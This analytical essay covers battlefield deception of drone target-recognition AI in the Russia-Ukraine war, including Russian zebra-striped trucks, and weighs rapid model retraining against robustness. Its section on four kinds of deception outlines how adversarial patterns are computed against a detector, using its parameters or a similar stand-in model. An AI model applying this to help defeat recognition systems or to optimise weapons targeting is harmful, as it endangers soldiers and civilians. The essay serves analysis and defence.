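# Rapid software updates as an answer to battlefield deception of AI

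## Deceiving drones that recognise targets, and the case for answering with updates

Automatic target recognition is software that detects, classifies and tracks military objects in sensor data, usually camera images. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that carry it. Current versions use machine learning. Engineers show a program many pictures, some with trucks in them, and the program learns its own rule for recognising trucks. That rule can fail on a truck that looks different from those in the pictures. In 2026 Russian crews began painting zebra stripes on their trucks, apparently to exploit this weakness.

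An army whose drones are being deceived can try to field a model that withstands disguises that were not in its training data. Or it can accept that any model will eventually fail and replace it quickly. In that case it photographs the disguised trucks, adjusts the model on those photographs, tests it, sends the new version to the drones, and repeats the process when the paint changes. Several recent analyses of the war favour quick replacement. Whether they are right depends partly on how the models work and partly on how much the models decide in flight.

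### How a detector learns and fails

A detector is a trained model that finds and labels objects in an image or a sound recording. To build one for images, people first draw boxes round the objects in thousands of frames and give each box a label, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training software runs each picture through the model, compares the output with the human labels, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* (2026), Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explains that the algorithm learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label.

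This procedure does not distinguish the features that make something a truck from those that merely tend to appear with trucks. If most Russian trucks in the training pictures are forest green and carry a painted Z, the colour and the letter will probably become part of the rule, because they reduce the error just as wheels do.

A drone that recognises targets carries a trained model's parameters, not the photographs used to train it. People often describe the drone as comparing its camera picture with stored examples, which is close enough for most purposes. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes it roughly this way in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, and adds that the software does not understand a situation as an operator does. Because the drone stores no photographs, adding one new picture cannot fix a blind spot. Someone has to retrain the model, adjusting its parameters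 on new examples, and then load the updated model onto the aircraft.

For each patch of the picture that might hold an object, a detector outputs a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The drone's software discards every detection that scores below a threshold the engineers chose beforehand. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an ordinary green truck scores 0.9, so a box appears round it on the operator's screen. The same truck in stripes scores 0.35, and no box appears. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 brings the striped truck back, but also puts boxes round every shed, haystack and civilian van that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. A lower threshold therefore means fewer missed targets but more false ones, and reducing both at once takes a better model.

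Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the examples in the model's training. The model's scores are reliable only for images similar to those examples, so a striped truck may get a low score as a truck or, worse, a high score as something else. People can still easily recognise the truck from its wheels, its shadow and the road, and they know that paint does not turn it into another object. Humphreys thinks the classifier would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to learn to recognise them.

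The weakness is not limited to stripes. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, West, Keene and colleagues point out that learning from labelled examples assumes the training data represent the place where the system will work. They write that this assumption rarely holds in war, where data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately made misleading by an enemy.

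### Four kinds of deception

New training pictures help against some deceptions much more than others, so it is worth keeping four of them apart.

Hiding part of a vehicle behind a net, a tree line or a bush lowers the recognition model's score because fewer of the features it learned are visible. Retraining on partly hidden vehicles helps until too few pixels of the vehicle are visible for any model to recognise it.

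A crew can also leave the whole vehicle in plain sight and change its appearance, for example with stripes. US Marines did something similar in an exercise that West and colleagues retell, getting past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by walking in single file. Others hid under cardboard boxes, which is nearer to concealment. The system's training data included no people moving like that. Retraining looks most promising against this kind of deception, because the object is fully visible and the model lacks only examples of it. West and colleagues say that the Marines would not have had the same success on later days against a retrained model. That seems likely, but it is a prediction, since they don't describe a later day of the exercise.

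Decoys produce the opposite error. The detector reports a tank where there is only an inflatable one, and a drone is wasted on it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington that draws on dozens of interviews, ranks decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition and notes that they confuse both algorithms and operators. It also says that AI picks up subtle differences that expose decoys people miss. Both can be true if they apply to different decoys. Retraining works if the decoy differs from the real target somewhere in the image; otherwise, the remedy is another sensor. CSIS mentions a thermal camera on a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio, which lets operators tell a recently running vehicle from an abandoned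 one. More daylight photographs would not provide that information.

The fourth kind is a pattern that someone computes to mislead a particular model. The attacker looks for a pattern to print on the tarpaulin that makes the detector's average score for "truck" as low as possible across many distances, lighting conditions and angles. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how to change each spot of the pattern to reduce the score, using the same method engineers use to adjust the parameters to reduce an error. Without the parameters, the attacker can run the calculation on a similar model, and the resulting pattern sometimes misleads the intended model too.

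Zebra stripes need no such calculation, since Humphreys's explanation requires only that they be unfamiliar. But the information needed to compute patterns can be recovered from drones on the battlefield. Ukrainian specialists who opened a Russian drone in 2026 found its computer unencrypted and could read the code that specified what it had been trained to attack. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software to slow down copying, and encryption would also make it harder to compute patterns against that software. A new model version undoes some of the work put into computing patterns against the old one, which is a reason to update often even when no new disguise has appeared.

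### How much the software decides

All this matters only to the extent that a detector's output determines what happens. CSIS found in early 2025 that full autonomy, meaning a system that reaches its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, was not yet present on the battlefield. People still made the decisions to attack. A purchase of 10,000 drones with AI features equals about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built in 2024.

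In late 2026, the software is still ordinarily used to guide drones over the last stretch of flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules. The pilot flies the drone to the area and selects a car on his monitor. After a red flash confirms the lock, he lets go of the stick and the drone steers itself onto the car. The module is designed to take over for the last 500 metres, and jamming the radio at that stage has little effect. Several people interviewed by CSIS agreed that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though their figures don't come from a count of strikes.

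Most of that gain comes from steering, which relies little on the detector. Once a human has marked a patch of the picture, the tracker has to find the same patch in the next frame, and it hardly matters what the patch shows. In The Fourth Law's module, a neural network refines the target's outline as the drone closes in, so paint may do some harm even there, though probably not much.

Drones have become more autonomous since early 2025, more visibly on the Russian side than on the Ukrainian. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) says that Russia reportedly fielded the V2U in early 2025, a drone configured to select and attack targets without an operator after launch. CSIS found no such drones at that time. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS was asking Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, mostly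 about Ukrainian systems, and the strongest evidence on the V2U came later, from wreckage of late 2025 that lacked the communications equipment an operator would need. Around the same time, in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said that a system able to find and destroy targets by itself did not exist yet, although Ukraine had "partly implemented" it in some devices.

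On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia with no radio link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports a New York Times investigation's finding that the software on one of them selected what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building, and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Salon describes the strike as less than fully autonomous, because operators had chosen the petrol station and left only the final aim point to the software.

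Ukrainian officials insist that a human authorises every strike. The defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but the increase is hard to interpret without a starting figure. Salon notes that nobody has reliable numbers for either army, only the impression that such drones remain a small share of the total. But the ministry's tests that month required each drone to detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres with the pilot's hands off the controls, which takes a detector as well as a tracker.

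The scope for deceiving detectors is still limited but growing. A person still flies most combat drones remotely, and paint is unlikely to fool that person, as The Economist observed in an article summarised in UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*. Paint is useful when an operator relies on software to spot trucks. The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine sends against supply traffic well behind the front, reportedly lets an operator choose an object that AI may have flagged and then leave the drone to attack it, so one person can oversee several drones. Paint is more useful when the software must find a target again after the link drops, and most useful when there is no operator.

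### The argument for speed

A drone that will fly only once needs a cheap computer, and CSIS describes guidance modules that cost $50 to $100. Chips of that class run small models, which Ukrainian firms train on small datasets. CSIS reports that one advantage of this approach is how quickly engineers can retrain and replace the models as conditions change. Because both armies keep inventing ways to escape detection, the study treats regular retraining on fresh operational data as a normal part of running such a system.

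In *The Quick and the Dead*, a March 2026 Hudson Institute report, Clark, Crone and Patt turn this practice into a general theory, which they call Adaptation in Contact. Fighting and technical intelligence produce data, engineers use the data to change tactics, software and equipment, and the force receives the validated changes before the enemy can react to the previous ones. They argue that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better weapons, and they say they show this analytically as well as from Ukrainian experience.

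They argue that the advantage comes from what an organisation does between engagements. A clever decision during a fight helps the unit that made it only until the enemy finds a counter. An organisation that can produce each update before the enemy has countered the last one keeps its lead for as long as it keeps up that pace, so no single update has to last. Humphreys describes the same cycle with less enthusiasm and without advocating anything: engineers retrain the classifier on striped trucks, the Russians change the paint, and the process starts again.

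Clark and colleagues want each change validated before it is sent out. Their list of what the US military lacks includes simulation environments to stress-test changes, as well as channels to deliver them within hours. Brull (2026), in *The drone war is becoming a race to adapt, rather than perfect*, praises a looser cycle that aims for "good enough for now" and leaves much of the testing to the battlefield. He has a stake in the answer, since he runs a company that makes radar-absorbing fibres and would like Europe to pay for trials in Ukraine. His version is faster because validation takes time, but errors that validation would have caught then happen in the field.

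The evidence also has a gap. Clark and colleagues rely on Ukraine's naval drone campaign, in which teams changed hulls, payloads and autonomy after each engagement and drove the Black Sea Fleet from open water. The campaign is an impressive example of learning under fire, but not of retraining a detector. Retraining carries a risk that changing a hull does not, because the new model can fail to recognise objects that the previous version recognised. Engineers call such an error a regression, and it goes unnoticed until someone checks for it. Fast adaptation in general may win wars, but that does not make fast retraining of detectors a sound way to deal with deceptive paint.

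### Adaptability and robustness

Engineers have traditionally wanted a weapon to withstand deception on the day it enters service. Built-in robustness here means the ability of a newly fielded model to keep working against deceptions it has not encountered before.

West and colleagues distinguish robustness from adaptability. They define robustness as the ability to function despite disturbances and unexpected stresses, and give the example of an armoured vehicle that survives repeated hits. Adaptability requires a system to change in response to the enemy, as when engineers update a drone's recognition model overnight to recognise a new enemy uniform by morning. They also distinguish flexibility, which is a choice among options prepared in advance, and resilience, which is recovery after a failure and may only restore the state that failed. An army can want all of these, and West and colleagues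 say that robustness supports adaptability, but they argue that lasting advantage comes from frequent improvement between contacts.

One argument for robustness is that the first drones to meet a disguise have only the model they took off with. Updates also need links, staff and time, all of which a competent enemy will attack. And an enemy that has found a working disguise can hold it back until the morning of an offensive, when even a quick update would come too late.

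De Cubber pointed out that an army that trains its detector on military buses does not want it to generalise to school buses. A model that still recognises a truck under any paint, in any posture, or half covered uses looser criteria, so it also picks out more civilian vehicles. Some of the narrowness that makes these models easy to fool is therefore deliberate. Updating looks attractive because it can add striped military trucks to what the model recognises and leave the rest roughly unchanged, although retraining does not guarantee this.

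### Three claims

The argument for rapid updates bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

*The loop can be fast enough.* Let L be the update lag, the days from the first appearance of a countermeasure (any enemy change that makes the weapon less effective, such as paint, a decoy or jamming) to a working answer on the drones in use. Let T be the countermeasure interval, the days between one effective countermeasure and the next. If L is longer than T, the enemy will have a new countermeasure in use before the drones have an answer to the last one. L begins when the first truck with new paint drives past, which may be well before anyone notices the problem, because a detector leaves no record of a truck it failed to detect. West and colleagues want updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, which is a design goal rather than a measured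 result.

The case for a fast update loop has to show that the loop beats built-in robustness, not only that updates work. The same money and engineers could have gone into a model that fails less often to begin with, so the fair comparison is between these two uses of the same effort. The two also interact, because a more robust model makes the enemy work longer for each successful disguise, which lengthens T and gives a slow loop more time.

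*The errors are tolerable.* Missing a truck wastes a drone or an opportunity, but a false target can get civilians or one's own soldiers killed, and every hurried update could introduce one. Target recognition already makes many mistakes. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* in late 2026, calls the Russian technology imperfect and prone to a significant number of errors. West and colleagues want faster updates, but worry about soldiers and volunteer programmers who patch models on their own with no quality assurance. Whether errors are tolerable also depends on whether a person makes the decision to fire. DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of remotely controlled machine guns, uses AI to detect and track people but offers no automatic firing option, because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may be wearing the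 same uniform. The company told the BBC that it could enable automatic firing but wants more feedback from ground forces first.

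## The cycle of measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

Reporters and analysts followed Russia's striped trucks closely from the end of May 2026, so the start of this round is well documented publicly. Ukrainian drones hit the trucks, and Russian crews repainted them. It is much less clear whether Ukrainian engineers then retrained a detector and sent it back to the front.

### The campaign against the trucks

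Early in 2026 Ukraine sharply increased its attacks on Russian supply traffic far behind the front. Tochnyi, a group that counts strikes from open sources, found at least 288 of these mid-range strikes in March, more than twice the February number, according to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks*. The pace barely changed in the first ten days of April, when 99 strikes made 9.9 a day against 9.3 in March, though the article presents this as a continued rise. These totals also include strikes on depots, trains, the power grid and air defences. For logistics vehicles alone, Tochnyi located 130 strikes in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph. A commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS (2026) gives the same figure as part of a rise that began in January.

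In May Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a programme called Logistics Lockdown to expand the campaign. Its main weapon was the Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft with a 2.2-metre wingspan and a take-off weight of about 15 kilograms. According to UNIAN's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*, it carries a warhead of up to 5 kilograms, cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and has a range of 150 to 190 kilometres. UNIAN names the maker as Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded, while Euromaidan Press names Swift Beat. RFE/RL gives the price as $6,000 and The Telegraph as about $4,600, either of which is low enough to justify using a Hornet against a truck.

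A Russian blogger quoted in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 text published by Modern Ghana, says a Hornet drone usually flies along a road at about 200 metres, picks out a target and attacks before the crew can react. The drone sends video to its operators by satellite or by mesh radio, a network in which drones relay each other's signals. Onboard software searches for vehicles and steers the final approach.

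The software does this much because of jamming. Ukraine also sends FP-1 and FP-2 drones against the same traffic, but pilots control those directly through a link that Russian jammers can interrupt. According to Euromaidan Press, this is why more units adopted drones like the Hornet. The Telegraph reports that the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. When a drone relies on its own detector to find trucks, Russian forces have a reason to paint the trucks to deceive it.

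### Stripes and swirls

*Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) describes a 30 May report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express on a KamAZ truck painted black and white. Russian channels were circulating similar pictures, and one blogger wrote that the crews wanted to confuse the Hornet drone's guidance. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV*, on the Russian site www1.ru, noted that the cab, body and even the wheels were painted, and that nobody had yet reported how well the paint worked.

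By 1 June, Russian trucks already had two patterns of dazzle paint. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes one of roughly straight stripes and another of leaf-like swirls, and includes pictures of both Ural and KamAZ trucks. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be the next step in the paint's evolution, which would fit the cycle of retraining and repainting that Humphreys predicted.

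The dates make it unlikely that the Russians painted the swirls in response to a retrained model. Only two days separate the Defense Express report from Newdick's article. In that time Ukraine would have had to collect pictures, retrain the model and put it on the Hornets, and the Russians would have had to notice and repaint. It is much more likely that different workshops tried different designs at about the same time. The date of a photograph also isn't the date of the paint job, so the swirls may even have come first. The second pattern does show how easily the Russians can vary their designs.

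De Cubber told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training data would certainly affect the detector's performance, but he did not say how much. If paint lowers a truck's detection score from 0.9 to 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the drone still detects the truck.

The Economist compared the stripes to earlier tricks against machine vision in an article that Infobae published in Spanish as *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026). In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle whose shell pattern led a computer to classify it as a rifle. Others made road stickers that sent a Tesla's driving software into the oncoming lane. The patterns on the Russian trucks were probably less sophisticated. Researchers usually compute such patterns against a model, and there is no sign that the Russian painters had the Hornet's. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures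 Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* relays a Defense Express report that Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet without the software that makes it work. The painters could have tried patterns on another detector, but zebra stripes and leafy swirls look more like guesses.

A closer precedent is the tyres that Russian crews began laying on the wings of parked bombers in about August 2023. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings. She gave no figures, but she had access to such models and no obvious reason to exaggerate the tyres' effect. Newdick also cites her warning that programmers could spend a great deal of time on a vision problem and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

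### Doubts about the paint

The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint in the First World War to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. Ukrainian analysts cited by UNIAN saw practically no sense in reviving it, because the original misled optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships and algorithms work on quite different principles. The objection is fair, but Humphreys's argument does not depend on the analogy with dazzle paint.

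The human operator is a more serious problem for the crews who paint their trucks. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation body, told RFE/RL that a person authorises every strike. Defense Express thought the stripes would do little once an operator had the truck in his sights, beyond perhaps a psychological effect. Newdick accepts that a person usually stays involved, but thinks the crews were targeting the earlier phase, when the drone searches a road by itself. If the detector flags nothing, an operator watching several drones may never look at the right screen. But a zebra-striped truck is far more conspicuous than a green one to an operator who does look, so the paint helps only where Ukrainians are unlikely to be looking.

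Thermal cameras show a running engine whatever the colour of the bonnet. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article carried by Modern Ghana, Branka Marijan of the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares says that dazzle paint offers very little protection if drones detect mainly by heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London adds that much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature. Marijan was speaking of Ukrainian drones in general, but UNIAN's description of the Hornet mentions optical recognition and not a thermal camera. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the stripes doubted that they would affect modern algorithms at all.

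The pattern could even help drones find Russian vehicles. Newdick points out that engineers might train a drone to look for it specifically, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and any vehicle wearing it must be Russian. The model would then use the stripes as the same kind of cue as the painted Z. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may also flag a logo on a civilian van or a print on the side of a building. Her concern is serious because Hornets look for targets on roads that military and civilian traffic share.

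### What became of the stripes

Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL in June that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. In July a Brave1 spokesperson told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster. Both statements may well be true, but "adapting" could mean retraining the detector, lowering its confidence threshold, fitting other cameras, or telling operators to watch for zebra-striped camouflage, which needs no software.

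As of November 2026, there seems to be no public measurement of how the stripes affect Hornets, and nobody involved appears to have confirmed retraining a model on striped trucks. A fair measurement would compare how often the detector flags painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads. Strike videos don't allow that comparison because they show only the trucks that a drone found. Even a video of a burning striped truck would be weak evidence that the detector recognized it, since a person may have picked it out.

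There is better evidence that other Russian measures worked. After the summer, a Ukrainian senior lieutenant with the call sign Alex wrote that enthusiasm for Hornets had finally subsided, partly because the Russians were gradually learning to counter them. UNIAN's summary of his post does not mention paint. A gunner in an air defence team told the Russian defence ministry that his unit uses jamming and small arms against Hornets, and that a shotgun is sometimes the most effective weapon. The Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty carried his account, which also accuses Hornet operators of flying them close to civilian cars for cover. The Russian drone centre Rubicon has filmed a Hornet in the sights of one of its interceptor drones, and Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) uses a frame from that video.

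Russian drivers also changed their routines. A technician in a Russian drone regiment told the TASS agency that trucks now stop at least 40 kilometres from the front, Lenta.ru reported in August. Buggies and "bukhanka" vans, a boxy Soviet design that civilians also drive, carry the cargo the next 20 kilometres, and soldiers take it the rest of the way on foot or by quad bike. This may make detection harder than stripes do, because a model trained to find large army trucks has to learn to recognise a different vehicle that looks like ordinary traffic. The vans are still vulnerable, however. Ukrainian footage shows a Hornet about to hit a bukhanka.

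### The race over radio links

Most accounts of rapid adaptation in Ukraine draw on the contest over the radio link between pilot and drone, which has run for most of the war. Efforts to fool detectors with paint, and to counter that deception, are only a few months old.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands or the drone's video, so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Drone makers can move to a frequency the jammer does not cover, and the makers of jammers and detectors then have to follow. In September 2025 a Russian company announced that it was producing devices to warn of interceptor drones on a new frequency, 7.2 gigahertz, according to a survey of Russian drone adaptations that autumn by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. Changing frequency generally requires new radios and antennas, but no retraining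 of detectors.

A second way to avoid jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so jammers cannot block them. Armies guided missiles by wire decades ago. Russian forces used fibre-optic drones to serious effect from the middle of 2024, and a year later Ukraine was still racing to match their production. The cable adds weight. When Russia began fitting it to the Molniya, a very cheap fixed-wing drone, in September 2025, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov pointed out that it would reduce both the warhead and the range. According to Army Recognition, small attack drones could previously reach 10 to 20 kilometres behind the front, and can reach 25 to 50 with fibre. Hornets can fly several times as far.

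The remaining option is to let software steer the last stretch, as The Fourth Law's module does. Both armies have worked on this since at least 2023, with poor early results. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. That summer, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that weak guidance algorithms were holding his industry back. In May 2025 another Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of tests, still called the technology "raw". It usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but small quadcopters lost moving targets and could not recognise anything from 500 metres. Fibre was simple and already worked, so both armies concentrated on it.

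Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees the stripes as the latest step in this sequence. Drones led to jamming, which pushed developers both towards autonomy and back to the old technique of wire guidance. She sees dazzle paint as another old idea that new technology has made relevant again. By her account, Russia's success with jamming helped create the drones that its crews now paint their trucks to counter.

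Restrictions on satellite service can also disrupt the link. Ukraine's mid-range drones depend heavily on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Militarnyi reports that SpaceX restricted the service without warning on the night of 14 October 2026, at the request of the White House. Service returned after protests, but *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that since 10 November drone units have again faced a speed limit of 100 miles an hour (about 160 kilometres an hour) over occupied territory. Neither SpaceX nor the US government has admitted responsibility. The limit is above a Hornet's cruising speed, so it should affect faster drones more, but pilots say that the connection sometimes fails at low speed too.

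Switching to another provider is slow. UA.News' *Starshield's speed restrictions are hampering the operations of Ukrainian drones* explains that manufacturers set up many Ukrainian drones for SpaceX's service, and that units often have to send the drones back to the factory to use another. Rapid software updates do not help much with this kind of problem.

### Russian adaptation

Accounts of rapid adaptation often feature Ukrainian start-ups, but Russia has adapted quickly too, and on some measures it has done better.

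Russia adapted its reconnaissance drones to evade Ukraine's interceptor drones, which chase them and ram them or explode beside them. In October 2024 Russian developers began fitting ZALA reconnaissance drones with receivers that pick up an interceptor's radio signal. By early September 2025 most Supercam drones had similar equipment. When the receiver detects a strong signal nearby, the drone automatically starts evasive manoeuvres, and the equipment jams the video the interceptor's pilot uses to aim. In March 2025 Beskrestnov also saw extra cameras on Russian drones for spotting interceptors. The receivers work without a trained detector because a strong signal on a known frequency is enough to trigger them. The cameras depend on image recognition, which gives Ukraine a reason to disguise its interceptors.

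Both armies now disguise drones as well as vehicles. The Economist reported in July 2026 that some Russian drones also carry dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptors to identify. The technician who described the new truck routine said that Ukraine makes Hornets look like birds, and that from the ground they are very hard to distinguish from real birds.

Russia has also put target recognition on cheap aircraft. In September 2026 Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on technology, told the Ukrainian outlet DOU that Russia had enabled AI control that year on the V2U and on new Molniya drones. An operator can send such a drone in a given direction and instruct it to attack the first warehouse it detects. The Molniya worried him most because it is Russia's cheapest drone and flies along the whole front. According to Gwara Media's summary (2026), he said that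 Ukraine began using AI to search for targets earlier and has its own prototypes, but that Russia scaled up the technology very fast. He said Ukraine's specialists concentrate on analysing reconnaissance video to find where the enemy hides things.

Beskrestnov gives no production figures, and an adviser who wants more money for Ukrainian AI has some reason to raise alarm. But he is conceding a lead to the enemy, and others describe the same pattern in other technologies. Open Forum's *Brains v brutality*, an article by David Kirichenko, quotes Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, who thinks that the real competition is in producing more and that innovation is not decisive. Kirichenko adds that decentralised procurement helped Ukraine move quickly in the first years of the war, but by 2025 had also left it with many incompatible systems. This could matter a lot for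 detectors, because an army with fifty types of drone may need to adapt and test a new model for each type, while an army with one widespread type can retrain a single model.

Russian claims about how well these systems detect targets are weaker evidence. In August 2026 the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika said, without presenting a test, that Russian drones with AI can find vehicles even under tree crowns, and Lenta.ru repeated the claim. A thermal camera can sometimes detect a vehicle through thin foliage, and so can a good detector if enough of the vehicle is visible.

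### The sceptical view of 2025

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Machine-vision drones could not yet distinguish targets on their own. Footage showed the Lancet-3 hitting some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show it attacking camouflaged targets. The institute expected ordinary piloted drones to continue to dominate over the coming months because they were cheaper and easier to adapt.

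This description was sound for mid-2025, but parts of it dated quickly. A Ukrainian manufacturer had said that small drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Sixteen months later, Ukraine's defence ministry was testing whether drones could recognise a moving vehicle at that distance. RSIS says Ukraine uses AI-guided mid-range drones en masse. The institute had itself noted an early warning on the Russian side, a drone that flew in groups of two to six, chose its own targets and needed nobody to approve the final strike. The Russians painted the wings of these drones different colours so that they could recognise one another by machine vision. According to Beskrestnov, AI has since moved from experimental drones like these to the cheapest one Russia makes.

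Other parts of the institute's account are still accurate. People still fly most combat drones remotely. The institute also reserved the term AI for systems that improve from mission data on their own, and said that drones with machine learning still need people to retrain them for new conditions. As far as public descriptions show, that remains true of the drones in this war, and it is a premise of the argument for fast updates.

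### How long a cycle takes

Kirichenko reports that new battlefield technologies in the war lasted about seven months before replacement in 2022, but only four to six weeks by early 2025. He does not say how the figures were compiled. They cover battlefield technology in general, so they do not show how quickly Ukraine retrains a detector. They also measure how long a technology stayed in service, which is closer to the interval between countermeasures than to the time it takes to answer one.

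The table compares his figures with other intervals from the war. Durations that no source states are calculated from the dates of the events.

| What happened | Time | What it concerns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies in service before replacement | About 7 months (2022), 5–6 months (2023), 3–4 months (2024), 4–6 weeks (early 2025) | Battlefield technology in general | Open Forum |
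| Trends in the war change | Every few months | Tactics and airframes | UNIAN |
| Russia goes from a first known Orlan drone carrying smaller attack drones to regular use of cheap Molniyas for this | About 1 month (August to September 2025) | Airframes and tactics | Institute for the Study of War |
| Interceptor warning receivers spread from ZALA drones to most Supercams | About 11 months (October 2024 to September 2025) | Radios | Institute for the Study of War |
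| Ukraine tries to match Russia's fibre-optic drones | About a year, and unfinished in June 2025 | Control links, in place of radios | Institute for the Study of War |
| A second paint pattern follows the first report of stripes | 2 days at most | Enemy camouflage | Newdick |
| Engineers update a recognition model after a new observation | 24–48 hours, as a goal | Retrained detector | West and colleagues |
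| Ukraine retrains the Hornet's detector on painted trucks | No public figure | Retrained detector | None |

None of these is a measured time for retraining a detector against visual deception. Most of the fast iteration documented in this war concerns radios, cables, airframes and tactics, and much of the plausibility of the argument for rapid updates comes from those examples. The same engineers and contacts with frontline units would presumably help with detectors too, but a short cycle for one kind of change is weak evidence of a short cycle for another. Times vary enormously even within a single army. Kirichenko reports that Ukrainian volunteers waited nine months for certification of a mobile drone repair workshop, although they had written the certification criteria themselves.

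Detectors are also likely to be harder to update than radios. When a jammer cuts a link, the pilot's screen fills with noise and he knows within seconds that something is wrong. He gets no such warning when a detector misses a truck. A replacement radio is also easy to check by flying it near a jammer and seeing whether the picture holds, while a new detector has to be checked for regressions across a wide range of vehicles and backgrounds.

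Russia also needs more time and work to counter a new radio frequency than a retrained detector. It must design a jammer for the frequency, build it and get it to the front in quantity, so a change of frequency may give Ukraine weeks or months. Crews need only white paint and an afternoon to respond to a retrained detector. However, they know even less than Ukrainian engineers about what works. A striped truck that arrives safely may have fooled a detector, or there may have been no drone over the road that day. Crews can't easily tell when Ukraine has retrained the model, or whether the next pattern is any better than the last, without a captured Hornet that still has its software.

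## From combat footage to a retrained model

Before engineers can retrain a detector on repainted trucks, somebody has to notice that the drones are missing them. The engineers then have to get footage of such trucks, select and label frames, retrain the model, and confirm by testing that it does better than the old one. The update lag includes all of this time. Most public information about these steps in Ukraine concerns Avengers, a team in the Ministry of Defence, and Zvook, a network of microphones.

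### Noticing a missed truck

When a drone is wasted on a decoy, its operators often have video of the mistake, but engineers learn that a model failed to detect a truck only if a person or another sensor saw the truck.

In Ukraine, people watching reconnaissance video often catch the software's mistakes. Drones stream the video to VEZHA, part of the army's battle-management system, DELTA. CSIS describes how several operators can watch one stream together, log the tanks and artillery strikes they see, and attach screenshots, while software analyses video from the same system. If an operator logs a truck that the software did not report, engineers have a record and a picture of what it missed.

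The software detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, an August 2026 announcement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. In late 2025, the deputy defence minister told the BBC it was processing 50,000 streams a month. The ministry does not explain how it counted "all" targets. If people counted them, any vehicle that both they and the software missed would be left out of the total, and the true detection rate would be below 70 percent.

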